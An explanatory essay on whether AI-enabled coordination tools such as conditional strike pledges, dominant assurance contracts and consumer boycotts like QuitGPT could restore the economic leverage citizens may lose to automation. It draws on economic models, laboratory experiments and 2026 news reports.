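# Can AI coordination tools replace lost economic leverage?

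## What gives citizens bargaining power, and what coordination adds

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms from another party. Ordinary citizens have a good deal of it, largely because governments and employers need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A group has *leverage* when it can impose a loss on another party by withholding something that party needs. Strikes and boycotts work this way.

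Several writers on artificial intelligence argue that most of this leverage will disappear if AI systems come to do most paid work. One possible replacement is *coordination tools*, software that helps many people find each other, agree, commit or act together. Examples include boycott apps, pledges that take effect only if enough other people sign, shared databases of what workers earn, online platforms that gather opinions and show where people agree, and AI agents that negotiate or buy on a person's behalf. These tools all make collective action easier. Whether that could restore the power people used to draw from their labour depends on how labour gave them that power.

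### Why governments and firms needed people

People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott, or choose what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people get at least as much influence from the fact that institutions depend on them. Governments and firms need human labour and judgement, so they have reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of output for over a century.

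Governments also depend on citizens for taxes, recruits and officials, and they need most people to obey the law and pay what they owe without being forced. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people, who can refuse orders.

Scholars dispute how far this dependence explains democracy. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed the literature on why elites agreed to share power, and kept three explanations. The first is war. Rulers found it easier to raise mass armies when they gave political rights to the people who served, and European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Citizens who paid higher taxes to fund wars also demanded the vote in return. The second is skilled labour. By the late nineteenth century, owners of capital in Britain and the United States relied on educated workers, which gave those workers bargaining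 power. The third is economic growth that narrowed the gap between rich and poor. Elites then had less to fear from poor voters who might tax them, particularly as capital became easier to move abroad.

War and skilled labour fit the definition of leverage, since soldiers and workers could withhold their service or labour. Growing equality worked differently, by leaving elites with less to lose from making concessions, whether or not anyone threatened them.

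Another popular explanation that von Knebel finds weak is that armed citizens frightened their rulers into democracy. Gun ownership and democracy are only weakly correlated across countries, and Libyans, who owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. He concludes that elites' fear of removal probably did not drive the rise of democracy. That goes further than his evidence, because gun ownership has little bearing on unarmed crowds, general strikes or riots. Fear of disorder therefore remains a plausible explanation, and von Knebel himself cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that elites in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany extended the vote to prevent unrest.

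He doubts two further claims. Mass schooling took decades to pay off and its benefits were spread over all employers, so a single industrialist had little to gain from supporting it. The evidence that democracies are more innovative is also mixed. One study of 132 countries over 37 years found autocracies less innovative, while others found no link. His work is a review of other people's findings, and modern democracy is too recent to provide many cases.

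### What automation would remove

The case that AI threatens this arrangement draws heavily on the history of oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine assume that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and affect whether the powerful keep their position. The financial reason weakens when a government relies on oil or minerals instead of its citizens' taxes. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, and many rentier states neglect schools, courts and public health because improving them would not raise the government's income.

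Drago and Laine expect AI to put every government and large firm in a position similar to an oil state's. A state that taxes a few very profitable AI companies has no financial reason to educate a workforce. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its wells, army and ministries, and its oil will one day run out. They suggest watching public budgets for early signs of this change. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

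The same reasoning applies to customers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues note that most people can spend money only because they earn it, so consumers lose influence as wages shrink. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would reduce a government's need for police and soldiers, who might refuse orders. Von Knebel adds that automation may widen inequality, which would make redistribution more expensive for elites just when they need other people least. He allows for some exceptions. For instance, citizens whose taxes fund a war might keep some influence over the government fighting it.

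If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would stay fed. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would reverse the bargaining relationship, because the state could then withhold something citizens need.

Oil states also provide the main counter-evidence, because they have turned out so differently. Norway built a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and its national fund now holds over $300,000 per resident. *The Intelligence Curse* takes a sharper comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from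 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt.

So people whose labour the state hardly needed did win something. Drago and Laine give three reasons not to count on this happening again. The ruler still has an incentive to neglect people, a regime that bought off its opponents can go back to repressing them, and a government with advanced AI could detect a revolt early and defeat it with drones. The last reason matters most, but it is a forecast about surveillance and weapons that can't be tested against the record of oil states.

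Other objections concern the economics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) identifies another reason the owners of machines may need workers: savings from wages help finance the machines. The paper defines "breakaway" as the point when automation no longer needs those savings. An economy could automate most production well before then. In the paper's model, total labour income can also collapse while average pay in the remaining human jobs holds steady or rises.

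Workers can have good pay without having leverage, however. Borretti, in the essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, imagines an economy in which displaced workers find pleasant jobs as fitness instructors, craft brewers and personal chefs. If they all went on strike, nothing vital would stop. He proposes that a group has power when it can coordinate and can either fight or do essential work. Medieval peasants grew all the food, so they could have hurt their lords, but they were too scattered and illiterate to organise. People in a fully automated economy would be in constant contact but have nothing essential to withhold. Borretti concedes that rich countries have moved most of their workers into services without becoming less free. He answers that the minority still in essential work can paralyse a country like France on everyone's behalf. He admits that this is hard to falsify, since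 it implies that nothing will look wrong until machines replace the last dockers and lorry drivers.

### The free-rider problem

Even a group with plenty of leverage may fail to use it. The standard explanation is the *free-rider problem*, which the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a boycott would force a company to refund $20 to each of its million customers, and joining costs each customer $5 in inconvenience. If everyone joins, everyone ends up $15 better off. But a single customer's choice makes almost no difference to whether the boycott succeeds, and customers who don't join get the refund too. Each customer therefore does best by staying out, and if enough people reason this way, the boycott collapses.

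Olson concluded that small groups tend to beat large ones. Five firms that want a tariff can organise easily, and each stands to gain a lot. The millions of shoppers who pay for the tariff are hard to organise, and each loses only a little. Large groups need an extra incentive that only participants receive. Organising is easier when each contribution makes the next one more valuable, because a committed core can then draw others in.

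Coordination tools make organising easier, but telling people that others will turn up can backfire. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with more than 1,200 students at a Hong Kong university before the city's annual 1 July protest march. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and how many classmates they thought would go. The day before, they told a random subset how many classmates planned to attend. Students who had guessed too low then expected a bigger march, and went less often than similar students who had not received the figure. Students who had guessed too high expected a smaller march, and went more often.

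Free-riding would produce this pattern, although the researchers also found signs of other motives. Some students may have wanted to show their commitment, which joining a small march does better, and some may have feared that a large march would provoke a crackdown. Cantoni and colleagues expect the result to hold mainly for long-running movements in places with some civil liberties. In a single, decisive uprising, large numbers may well attract more people. The finding is still a problem for designers of coordination tools, because a running total of supporters is among the easiest features to build and could discourage some people from joining.

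### Ten workers and one firm

Suppose a tool solved the free-rider problem completely. A small example shows how much the group would gain. Ten workers and a firm together produce goods worth 100. If one worker leaves, the firm still makes 98, because the other nine cover most of the gap. If all ten leave, it makes 40. The workers' *outside option*, which is what they get without a deal, is zero, and each deal evenly splits the loss it avoids.

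A worker who bargains alone can threaten the firm with a loss of 2 and gets half of that, so ten workers who bargain one at a time get 10 in all. If the ten bargain as a group, they can threaten a loss of 60 and get 30. Acting together triples their pay for the same work because the firm can no longer use nine of them to replace the tenth.

Now the firm buys machines that can do nearly everything the workers do. With all ten workers it still makes 100, and without any of them it makes 98. The group can threaten a loss of 2, and gets 1. If that loss is spread evenly, each worker alone can threaten a loss of 0.2 and gets 0.1, so the ten workers still get 1 in total.

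| | Firm makes without one worker | Firm makes without all ten | Workers' total, bargaining singly | Workers' total, bargaining together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 98 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| After automation | 99.8 | 98 | 1 | 1 |

Workers' bargaining power rests on the firm's *dependence* on them, which is how much the firm loses if the whole group stops cooperating. Automation has cut that loss from 60 to 2. Coordination multiplies what workers can get from a given level of dependence, but it cannot create dependence where there is none. The equal split is assumed for convenience, and a tougher group might win a larger share. But even if workers captured everything the firm saves by avoiding a stoppage, they would get 60 before automation and 2 after it.

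Political scientists have reached a similar result for governments. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) consider a government that has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, for example through a new tax. She can accept the loss, which gives her a payoff of 0. She can stop cooperating, by moving her money, working less or voting for someone else, which gives her a payoff of E. Or she can protest, which reduces her payoff by c, and see how the government responds. The government gains an additional L if she keeps cooperating.

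A protest succeeds only if the citizen can credibly threaten to withdraw her cooperation and the government values that cooperation more than the tax it took. If E is zero or less, she would keep cooperating even if ignored, so the government can keep the tax and has no reason to give way. If E is above zero, she would withdraw, and the government must choose between the tax, worth 1, and her cooperation, worth L. It gives way only if L is greater than 1.

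Coordination tools can help on several of these terms. They can reduce c. They can also let a million people act together, and a government may depend on a million taxpayers even if it doesn't depend on any one of them. But if AI pushes the value of the whole group's cooperation below what the government gains by ignoring the group, making protest easier changes nothing. Clark and colleagues deliberately assume that citizens have no collective action problem or have already solved it, so their model already gives citizens everything a perfect coordination tool could provide.

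The model also leaves out the damage done by the protest itself, because the government suffers that damage whether or not it concedes. The government responds to losses it can still avoid by conceding, so a march with no further action to follow gives it little reason to act.

Some of those who worry most about lost leverage still want better coordination. Kulveit and colleagues include tools for collective bargaining and AI delegates among their proposals. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes a more ambitious version in which personal AI agents bargain for citizens, but Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, expects such agents to help only marginally. In a companion essay to *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine would welcome AI that greatly improved coordination, but they expect AI to replace workers first. If the coordination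 tools arrive first instead, people could use them to secure lasting protections while their labour still gives them leverage.

### What citizens could still withhold

Labour is the largest thing that most people can withhold, and there are others. Automation would affect them unevenly.

- Spending hurts a firm directly when customers take it elsewhere, and no firm needs to employ its customers for this to work. It shrinks along with wages unless people have another income, and firms that sell mainly to other firms or to governments feel it least.
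- Data is something people supply whenever they write, click, drive or rate a purchase, and developers train AI systems on much of it. Its value as a threat depends on whether a developer can find a substitute. Savings belong in the same category for as long as automation needs outside finance.
- Votes do not lose their legal force when voters lose their jobs. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already highly democratic escaped the damage. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government which needs its citizens less would pay a lower price for weakening elections.
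- Legal rights let people sue, refuse consent or hold up a project. They can also create a dependence that did not exist before: a company that must by law obtain people's permission needs those people, however little their work is worth to it. Such rights are only as strong as the courts and officials who enforce them.
- Public order is costly to lose, and its loss hurts firms as well as governments. Oman suggests that the threat of disorder can win lasting benefits for people with little economic leverage. Cheap surveillance would weaken the threat.
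- The obedience of police and soldiers is the last resort, because a government that gives an order needs someone to carry it out. Citizens do not control it directly, though they can appeal to the people in uniform, who often come from the same families and towns. Autonomous weapons would remove it.

Votes and legal rights depend on rules that somebody has to uphold. The other items on the list impose a loss directly, and the size of that loss varies by target. A boycott that ruins a restaurant may not hurt a cloud computing company.

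This gives four questions to ask about any coordination tool that people have tried. What did its users withhold, or threaten to withhold? Whom did that hurt, and could that party grant what the users wanted? What did the software add to what they could have done without it? What did they win?

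## Pledges that bind only if enough people join

An *assurance contract* is a pledge that takes effect only if enough other people make it too. Crowdfunding sites, for example, collect a donor's pledge only if the project reaches its target. Organisers have borrowed the idea for strikes and protest marches because it removes one of the reasons people don't take part.

The economist Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains that reason with the example of a town facing a flood. A dike will save the town if it reaches six feet, and a lower one is useless. Each resident decides whether to help build it, with these payoffs:

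| | Others stay home | Others help |
|---|---|---|
| Resident stays home | 0 | 950 |
| Resident helps | −100 | 900 |

A resident who expects the others to help does best by staying home and free riding, because the dike will protect her anyway. But even someone who would never take advantage of her neighbours would stay home if she expected nobody else to help, because she would be wasting her effort on a dike that can't hold the river.

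Now suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up. A resident who turns up when too few others do now gets 0 instead of −100, because no work is done. Free riding continues, since a free rider still gets 950 and a worker 900. The mayor can stop that too by making the project depend on every resident signing up. A resident whose neighbours have all signed then gets 900 by joining them and 0 by refusing.

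But "nobody joins" is still an equilibrium, meaning no one can do better by changing only their own choice, because one signature achieves nothing if no one else has signed. In a town of 25 people, this game has more than 33 million equilibria, and the residents build the dike in only one of them. Tabarrok then assumes that signing up takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall. Anyone who expects the pledge to fail now has a reason not to sign, and the pledge fails if enough people expect it to.

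### Paying people when the pledge fails

Tabarrok's solution is to pay the people who signed if too few join. This payment is a *refund bonus*, and an assurance contract that includes one is a *dominant assurance contract*.

In a simple example, ten tenants plan to withhold their rent until their landlord replaces a broken heating system. For each tenant, the trouble and risk of taking part are equivalent to losing 50, and new heating is worth 80. The strike goes ahead only if all ten sign a pledge to take part. If fewer sign, an organiser pays 5 to each tenant who did. We assume for now that a strike always works.

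If the other nine sign, a tenant who signs gets 80 − 50 = 30, and a tenant who refuses cancels the strike and gets 0. If anyone else refuses, the strike is off whatever she does, so she gets the bonus of 5 for signing and 0 for refusing. Signing is better either way, so it is a dominant strategy, and she doesn't need to trust her neighbours or guess what they will do. All ten therefore sign, so the organiser never pays a bonus.

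The organiser could make a profit. Each tenant gains 30 from a successful strike, so each would agree to pay a fee of just under 30 if it went ahead. The organiser would risk at most nine bonuses, or 45. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push such fees down towards cost. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), he presents the device as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson, who concluded in 1954 that no decentralised pricing system could supply the right amount of a good that everyone shares.

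The guarantee disappears if the strike needs only eight of the ten tenants:

| Other tenants who sign | She gets, if she signs | She gets, if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | 30 | 80 |
| 7 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 or fewer | 5 | 0 |

If eight others have signed, a tenant does better by refusing, because she gets the heating without the trouble of striking. The bonus still rules out the outcome where nobody signs, because a lone signer would collect 5. In Tabarrok's model, such a group could settle on exactly eight people signing while the other two benefit without joining. But there are 45 ways to choose those two, every tenant would like to be one of them, and the contract doesn't determine who they are.

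Suppose instead that each of the ten signs with the same probability, set so that signing and refusing have the same expected payoff. With the bonus, each signs about 71% of the time and the strike goes ahead about 41% of the time, compared with 66% and 29% without it.

One remedy is to limit the benefits to those who signed. If the landlord repaired only the signers' flats, a tenant who refused would always get 0, and signing would be the best choice at any threshold. Tabarrok makes the same point about a bridge whose builders can turn away anyone who didn't contribute. This remedy doesn't suit many political gains, because a new law or a higher minimum wage usually covers people who did nothing to win it.

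Requiring everyone to sign has two weaknesses. The landlord can block the strike by paying one tenant 31 not to join. And if nine tenants sign, they may well want to go ahead without the tenth, so a tenant who expects this has good reason to hold out. Yu (2025), in *A General Theory of Holdouts*, finds that a unanimity rule works only if the organiser can commit to calling the deal off when anyone refuses. He offers this as a reason such rules are rare in practice, even though they would be effective.

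### When the landlord can refuse

A real landlord might wait out the strike. If he gives in only half the time, striking is worth 40 on average to each tenant but still costs 50, so each tenant who strikes can expect to lose 10.

The contract then stops working. A tenant who expects the other nine to sign does better by refusing, while one who expects the pledge to fail still signs to collect the 5. The group can therefore settle on nine signing and one refusing, which leaves the organiser owing 45 for a strike that never happens. A larger bonus wouldn't fix this, because it makes a failed pledge more rewarding without making the strike more worthwhile. Striking is worthwhile only if the landlord gives way more than five times in eight, since 50 is five eighths of 80.

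How often a landlord gives way depends largely on how much he would lose. A landlord who needs the rent to pay his mortgage is in a weak position, while one who owns a thousand other flats can wait. A refund bonus can get all ten tenants to join a rent strike, but it can't make the landlord need their rent. Organising has the same limit at the automated firm, because it can't make the firm need its ten workers.

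### Laboratory tests

Experiments have tested whether people respond to refund bonuses as the theory predicts. In the first, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2017) offered contributors to a shared project a bonus proportional to what each had proposed to give. People responded to the incentive broadly as expected, but they also made systematic errors.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, built something closer to a real crowdfunding site. Their data came from 280 Purdue University students, who played in groups of ten. If a project raised 300 experimental dollars within two minutes, every group member, including those who had given nothing, received a private benefit of 20 to 100 experimental dollars. Students could contribute as often as they liked but couldn't take money back, and their screens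 showed a running total. The researchers compared ordinary refunds with two kinds of bonus, each worth 20% of a student's contribution.

| | Projects funded | Success rate | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 74 of 170 | 43.5% | 86 |
| Bonus on all contributions | 133 of 220 | 60.5% | 29 |
| Bonus on first-minute contributions only | 154 of 230 | 67.0% | 50 |

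Both bonuses clearly beat a simple refund. The difference between their results could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost less because fewer contributions qualified for it.

Projects without a bonus tended to fail when they started slowly. Students seem to have taken a slow start to mean that others were free riding, so they held back too. About 22% of students gave nothing to the failed projects that had no bonus, compared with about 8% when there was one. In Cantoni and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, expecting others to join a march made Hong Kong students less likely to join. This may be because the march had no threshold and would take place with or without any particular student, while one student's contribution in the laboratory could decide whether a project succeeded.

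In theory, organisers of worthwhile projects never have to pay a bonus, but in practice they paid one about a third of the time, according to Tabarrok's talk in Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*. Cason and colleagues found that the extra successes could generate enough money to cover these bonuses. But a strike doesn't raise money, so its organisers would need a donor or a fee to cover them.

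Offering a bonus may also signal an organiser's confidence. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue in *Signaling Quality* that people with strong projects are more willing to offer one because they are less likely to have to pay it, so investors can treat the offer as evidence of quality. By the same logic, a strike organiser who put up money would be showing confidence that people would join.

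The newest experiment, which Tabarrok describes in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), comes closest to the case where only eight tenants have to sign. In the experiment, a buyer needs several owners to sell before a project can go ahead, and an owner who holds out can earn more than one who sells. By the second half of the sessions, owners offered a refund bonus had agreed to 35% more sales than owners who were not, and their groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

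Refunds without a bonus have a weaker record. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025), an experiment with a different kind of shared fund, found that contributions were only slightly higher when people automatically got their money back after a failure. This matters for political campaigns, which usually set a threshold but offer no bonus.

The stakes and risks were also much lower in the laboratory than in a labour dispute. Each project in the 2021 experiment was worth between 40 cents and $2 to each student. Once a group reached 300, the benefit arrived automatically. Nobody played an employer who could withhold payment or punish people for contributing.

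### Strike cards and a conditional march

General Strike US is using a conditional pledge to organize a general strike in the United States. The group asks people to sign a "strike card" and promises on its website, The General Strike, that a strike will happen once 11 million people have signed. It dates from 2022, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *The General Strike US* (2025).

The target of 11 million signatures is meant to represent 3.5% of the US population. The organisers cite research suggesting that movements of that size have never failed. That research counted people who took part in mass campaigns, so the pledge would reach the same level only if nearly everyone who signed also went on strike.

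According to The General Strike's *The Strike Card*, people can sign online or by post, and local organisers can collect signatures on paper and email in the number. The website displays a running total, but outsiders cannot check the emailed figures. An anonymous supporter on the discussion forum providence.root.sx wrote no later than October 2025 that "not even 400,000" people had signed. This is weak evidence, but if it is right, the campaign had reached less than 4% of its target after about three years.

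Another problem with the plan is that the strike organisers intend to draft specific demands, and decide whom to address them to, only after 6 million people have signed. Until then, people can't judge whether the strike would be worth what they would give up, or whether anyone could grant its demands. In the tenants' example, by contrast, each tenant knew that success was worth 80 and that the landlord could provide it.

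A smaller petition, MoveOn's *American General Strike*, set a threshold of two million signatures and had collected 50 by 26 January 2026. Its demands range from restoring the abortion rights of *Roe v. Wade* to bringing "all American war criminals" to justice, and no single employer or official could meet them.

A campaign against advanced AI uses the same device for a protest. The *March to Stop Superintelligence* page is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Visitors can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligent AI. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because they think a small one could send the wrong message. On 31 May 2026 the page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target, and 1,896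 requests for updates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was still inviting people to pledge in August.

The page's designer had earlier appealed for sign-ups in *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, when the count was 711, hoping that passing 1,000 would make the march look possible and attract more people. The count had passed 1,000 by the end of May but was still far below the threshold. The appeal also said that MIRI had not yet pushed hard for the march, so the low figure partly reflects a lack of publicity.

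One reader replied to that appeal that even with a month's notice, they would be free on fewer than half of all possible dates. Another had signed up twice and wasn't sure whether the site had counted both entries. Several discussed a lower threshold, such as 10,000, which might build momentum for a larger march later. The designer replied that recruiting 10,000 people would take about as much work as recruiting 100,000, and would use up favours from famous supporters. One reader would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000. A lower threshold is easier to reach, but it can make the event less worth attending.

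Marchers send a *costly signal*, an act that shows how much they care because it takes effort or money, but they don't withhold anything the government needs. The designer hopes that a large crowd would reassure officials who are worried about AI that they wouldn't be isolated if they spoke up. This could influence an already sympathetic politician, but probably not an opponent who expects no votes or strikes to follow.

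None of these pledges had reached its threshold at the latest count, so none has shown how many signers would keep their word.

Organisers who want action sooner usually set a date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that organisers of the national strike of 1 May 2026 privately expected several hundred thousand people and would have been delighted with a million. May Day Strong, the coalition that called the strike, later wrote that "millions" had joined. Turnout is hard to verify. A team that has tried to count every recent US strike called such political strikes "basically unquantifiable" in Jacobin's *Strikes Are Down, but Workers Are Rediscovering Their Power* (2026).

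A strike in Minnesota on 23 January 2026 had a clearer effect. *Next up after No Kings?* (People's World, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people marched against federal immigration enforcement and hundreds of businesses closed, and it credits the strike with forcing a partial withdrawal of federal agents. People's World supports the movement, and the government was also under other pressure. Still, unlike the national strike card, the strike had a specific grievance, a fixed day and a target that could grant what the strikers wanted.

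Some organisers tie action to an event instead of a headcount. Through the Static's *If Trump steals midterm elections, a general strike will ensue* (2026) reported that activists in twelve US cities and regions were preparing to strike if the Trump administration stole the November 2026 midterm elections. With this kind of pledge, people know when to act and what the dispute is about, but they have no assurance that others will turn up.

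### Why a promise to strike is hard to enforce

A crowdfunding site can collect money as soon as a project reaches its target, and the donor has nothing more to do. Strike pledges can't be carried out automatically, so people who sign a strike card have to decide again on the day of the strike, when their employer may be threatening to dismiss them.

Both problems that the assurance contract was meant to solve can return at that point. Suppose all ten tenants have signed, but the landlord would give way to nine. A tenant who quietly pays her rent gets 80, while the others get 30. If the strike does need all ten, a tenant who doubts her neighbours may pay her rent for fear of losing 50 on a failed strike.

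A deposit could make people keep their promises. Each tenant would give some money to a third party when she signed, and lose it if she broke the strike. She would then get 80 minus the deposit for breaking the strike and 30 for keeping her promise, so the deposit would have to be more than the 50 she would otherwise gain by breaking it. For a worker, that means at least the wages lost by striking, plus something for the risk of losing the job. The people with the most to gain from a strike are often the least able to afford a deposit that large.

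Refund bonuses are even harder to use without deposits, because people would sign just to collect the bonus. A $5 bonus on a strike pledge that stalled at 400,000 signatures would cost the organisers $2 million, and some of those signatures would be fake.

*A Smarter Kickstarter (with Alex Tabarrok)* suggests running these contracts as smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can hold money and release it automatically. People would then need to trust the organiser less, but the program would still need reliable information about who went to work and who stayed at home.

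A rent strike is easier to coordinate than a labour strike, because tenants can pay their rent into a shared account and leave it there until the dispute ends. Each tenant can see that the others have paid in, and the landlord can see how much rent they are withholding. A boycott has no such account. Pledge counts, like those of QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to stop using ChatGPT, don't show how many people have stopped.

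### What AI could add

AI could make it easier to find people who would join. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts probably can't raise much money under realistic conditions, because organisers struggle to identify large numbers of people who value the goal highly enough. It suggests that more capable AI might be better at finding them by predicting what people want.

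Better predictions would also help organisers choose a threshold. In one version of Tabarrok's model, the organiser doesn't know how much each person values the goal, and those values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The most profitable threshold for a large group is then about half its members, and the contract succeeds only half the time. An organiser who could estimate each person's willingness to join could invite a more suitable group, or set a threshold the group was more likely to reach.

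Software could also manage many small pledges at once. Some readers of the march proposal suggested a separate threshold for each city and another for the number of cities taking part. The designer's page offers a single national threshold. More complicated rules would be tedious to run by hand, but an AI system could track them and tell each person when the conditions for their group were met.

Checking whether people kept their pledges is harder. AI could look for duplicate sign-ups and compare receipts, photographs or work schedules with what people promised. But AI also makes fake supporters easier to create. And any record that proves someone went on strike would also help an employer find people to punish. General Strike US already lets people sign by post so they can stay out of its database.

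AI may be most valuable for identifying which signatures matter most. Eleven million strikers scattered across every occupation might do less damage to a particular company than a few thousand people whose work it can't replace. With good data on staffing and supply chains, an AI system could estimate which workers those are and how long the company could manage without them. The pledge could then take effect when enough of them had signed to cause a serious loss. Such a group would be harder to find as firms automated more of their work.

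## Consumer boycotts: QuitGPT and the shopping apps

People who join a boycott withhold spending instead of labour, so they can usually take part without risking their jobs. A boycott doesn't need a threshold either, because a customer who switches brands still gets something for her money even if nobody else does. In 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to stop using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

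### How QuitGPT grew

The campaign began over the millions of dollars that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Donald Trump. In *Raving Against the Machine* (2026), an interview with the tech whistleblowing nonprofit Psst.org, QuitGPT's organisers said that friends who heard about the donations quickly switched to another chatbot. The campaign's first Instagram post got 20 million views, and the organisers put much of their early effort into social media.

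QuitGPT demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to "Big Tech" super PACs, which are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. It also demanded that OpenAI refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI and its executives could grant both demands, so QuitGPT had a clearer target than the national strike card, whose organisers have yet to settle what they want.

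The number of supporters is harder to determine because the campaign counted several kinds of support together. In February, TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported just over 17,000 pledges on the campaign's website. That month, Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) reported that the campaign claimed 700,000 supporters, and also gave a figure of "tens of thousands" of sign-ups. By 2 March the campaign claimed 1.5 million supporters, which, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026), included anyone who had cancelled a subscription, signed up on the website or shared a boycott message on social media. A few days later, FOX 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) put the total at 2.5 million, again including people who had only shared the news.

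The organisers told Psst.org in May that 4.5 million people had joined, while Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, reported a claim of four million in June. The organisers estimated that just over 200,000 subscriptions had been cancelled. If that is right, fewer than one supporter in twenty stopped paying OpenAI because of the campaign. Many of the others may never have paid. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in March, so 4.5 million would be about 0.5% of them.

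### The Pentagon contract and the 295% figure

The campaign grew fastest after a dispute over military AI. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, wanted its contract with the US Department of Defense to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Talks collapsed on 27 February, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply the department's classified networks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, valued the deal at up to $200 million.

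The next day, a Saturday, 295% more Americans deleted the ChatGPT app than on Friday, according to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, which draws on estimates from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. Sensor Tower gave only the percentage, so the figure doesn't show how many people deleted the app. It could mean a rise from 1,000 deletions to 3,950, or from 10,000 to 39,500.

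Other figures in the same analysis give a better idea of the scale. Over the four days from 28 February, daily uninstalls averaged about three times the previous month's level. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were still only 2% lower than the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday. Website visits are stronger evidence that the campaign had an effect. On Sunday, US visits to ChatGPT's website were 17% lower than the previous week, while visits to Claude's were 6% higher.

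Several reports made the uninstall figure look more dramatic than it was. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) compared the 295% with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent", but the 9% was the average daily change in the number of uninstalls, not the share of users ChatGPT lost each day. An app that lost 9% of its users every day would have about 6% of them left after a month. QuitGPT's organisers have claimed a rise of almost 600%, about double Sensor Tower's figure.

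Deleting the app also doesn't necessarily lose OpenAI a customer, because people can still use the website and deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription. Cancellations would be better evidence, but the only estimate comes from the organisers, and Psst.org did not verify it.

Claude gained from the dispute. It rose from 124th in late January to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend. On 2 March, it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But some of that rise came before the dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Claude had been in the top ten since Anthropic's Super Bowl ads, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's.

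### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI amended the contract on 2 March, three days after agreeing to it, and published both versions of the relevant clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The original let the department use the system for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this wording left the department free to analyse location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from data brokers.

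The new wording prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

This was a real change on one of QuitGPT's demands, but it left gaps. Both new clauses cover only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. Intelligence agencies often collect Americans' data while targeting someone else. They call this "incidental" collection, and the department might argue that the clauses allow it.

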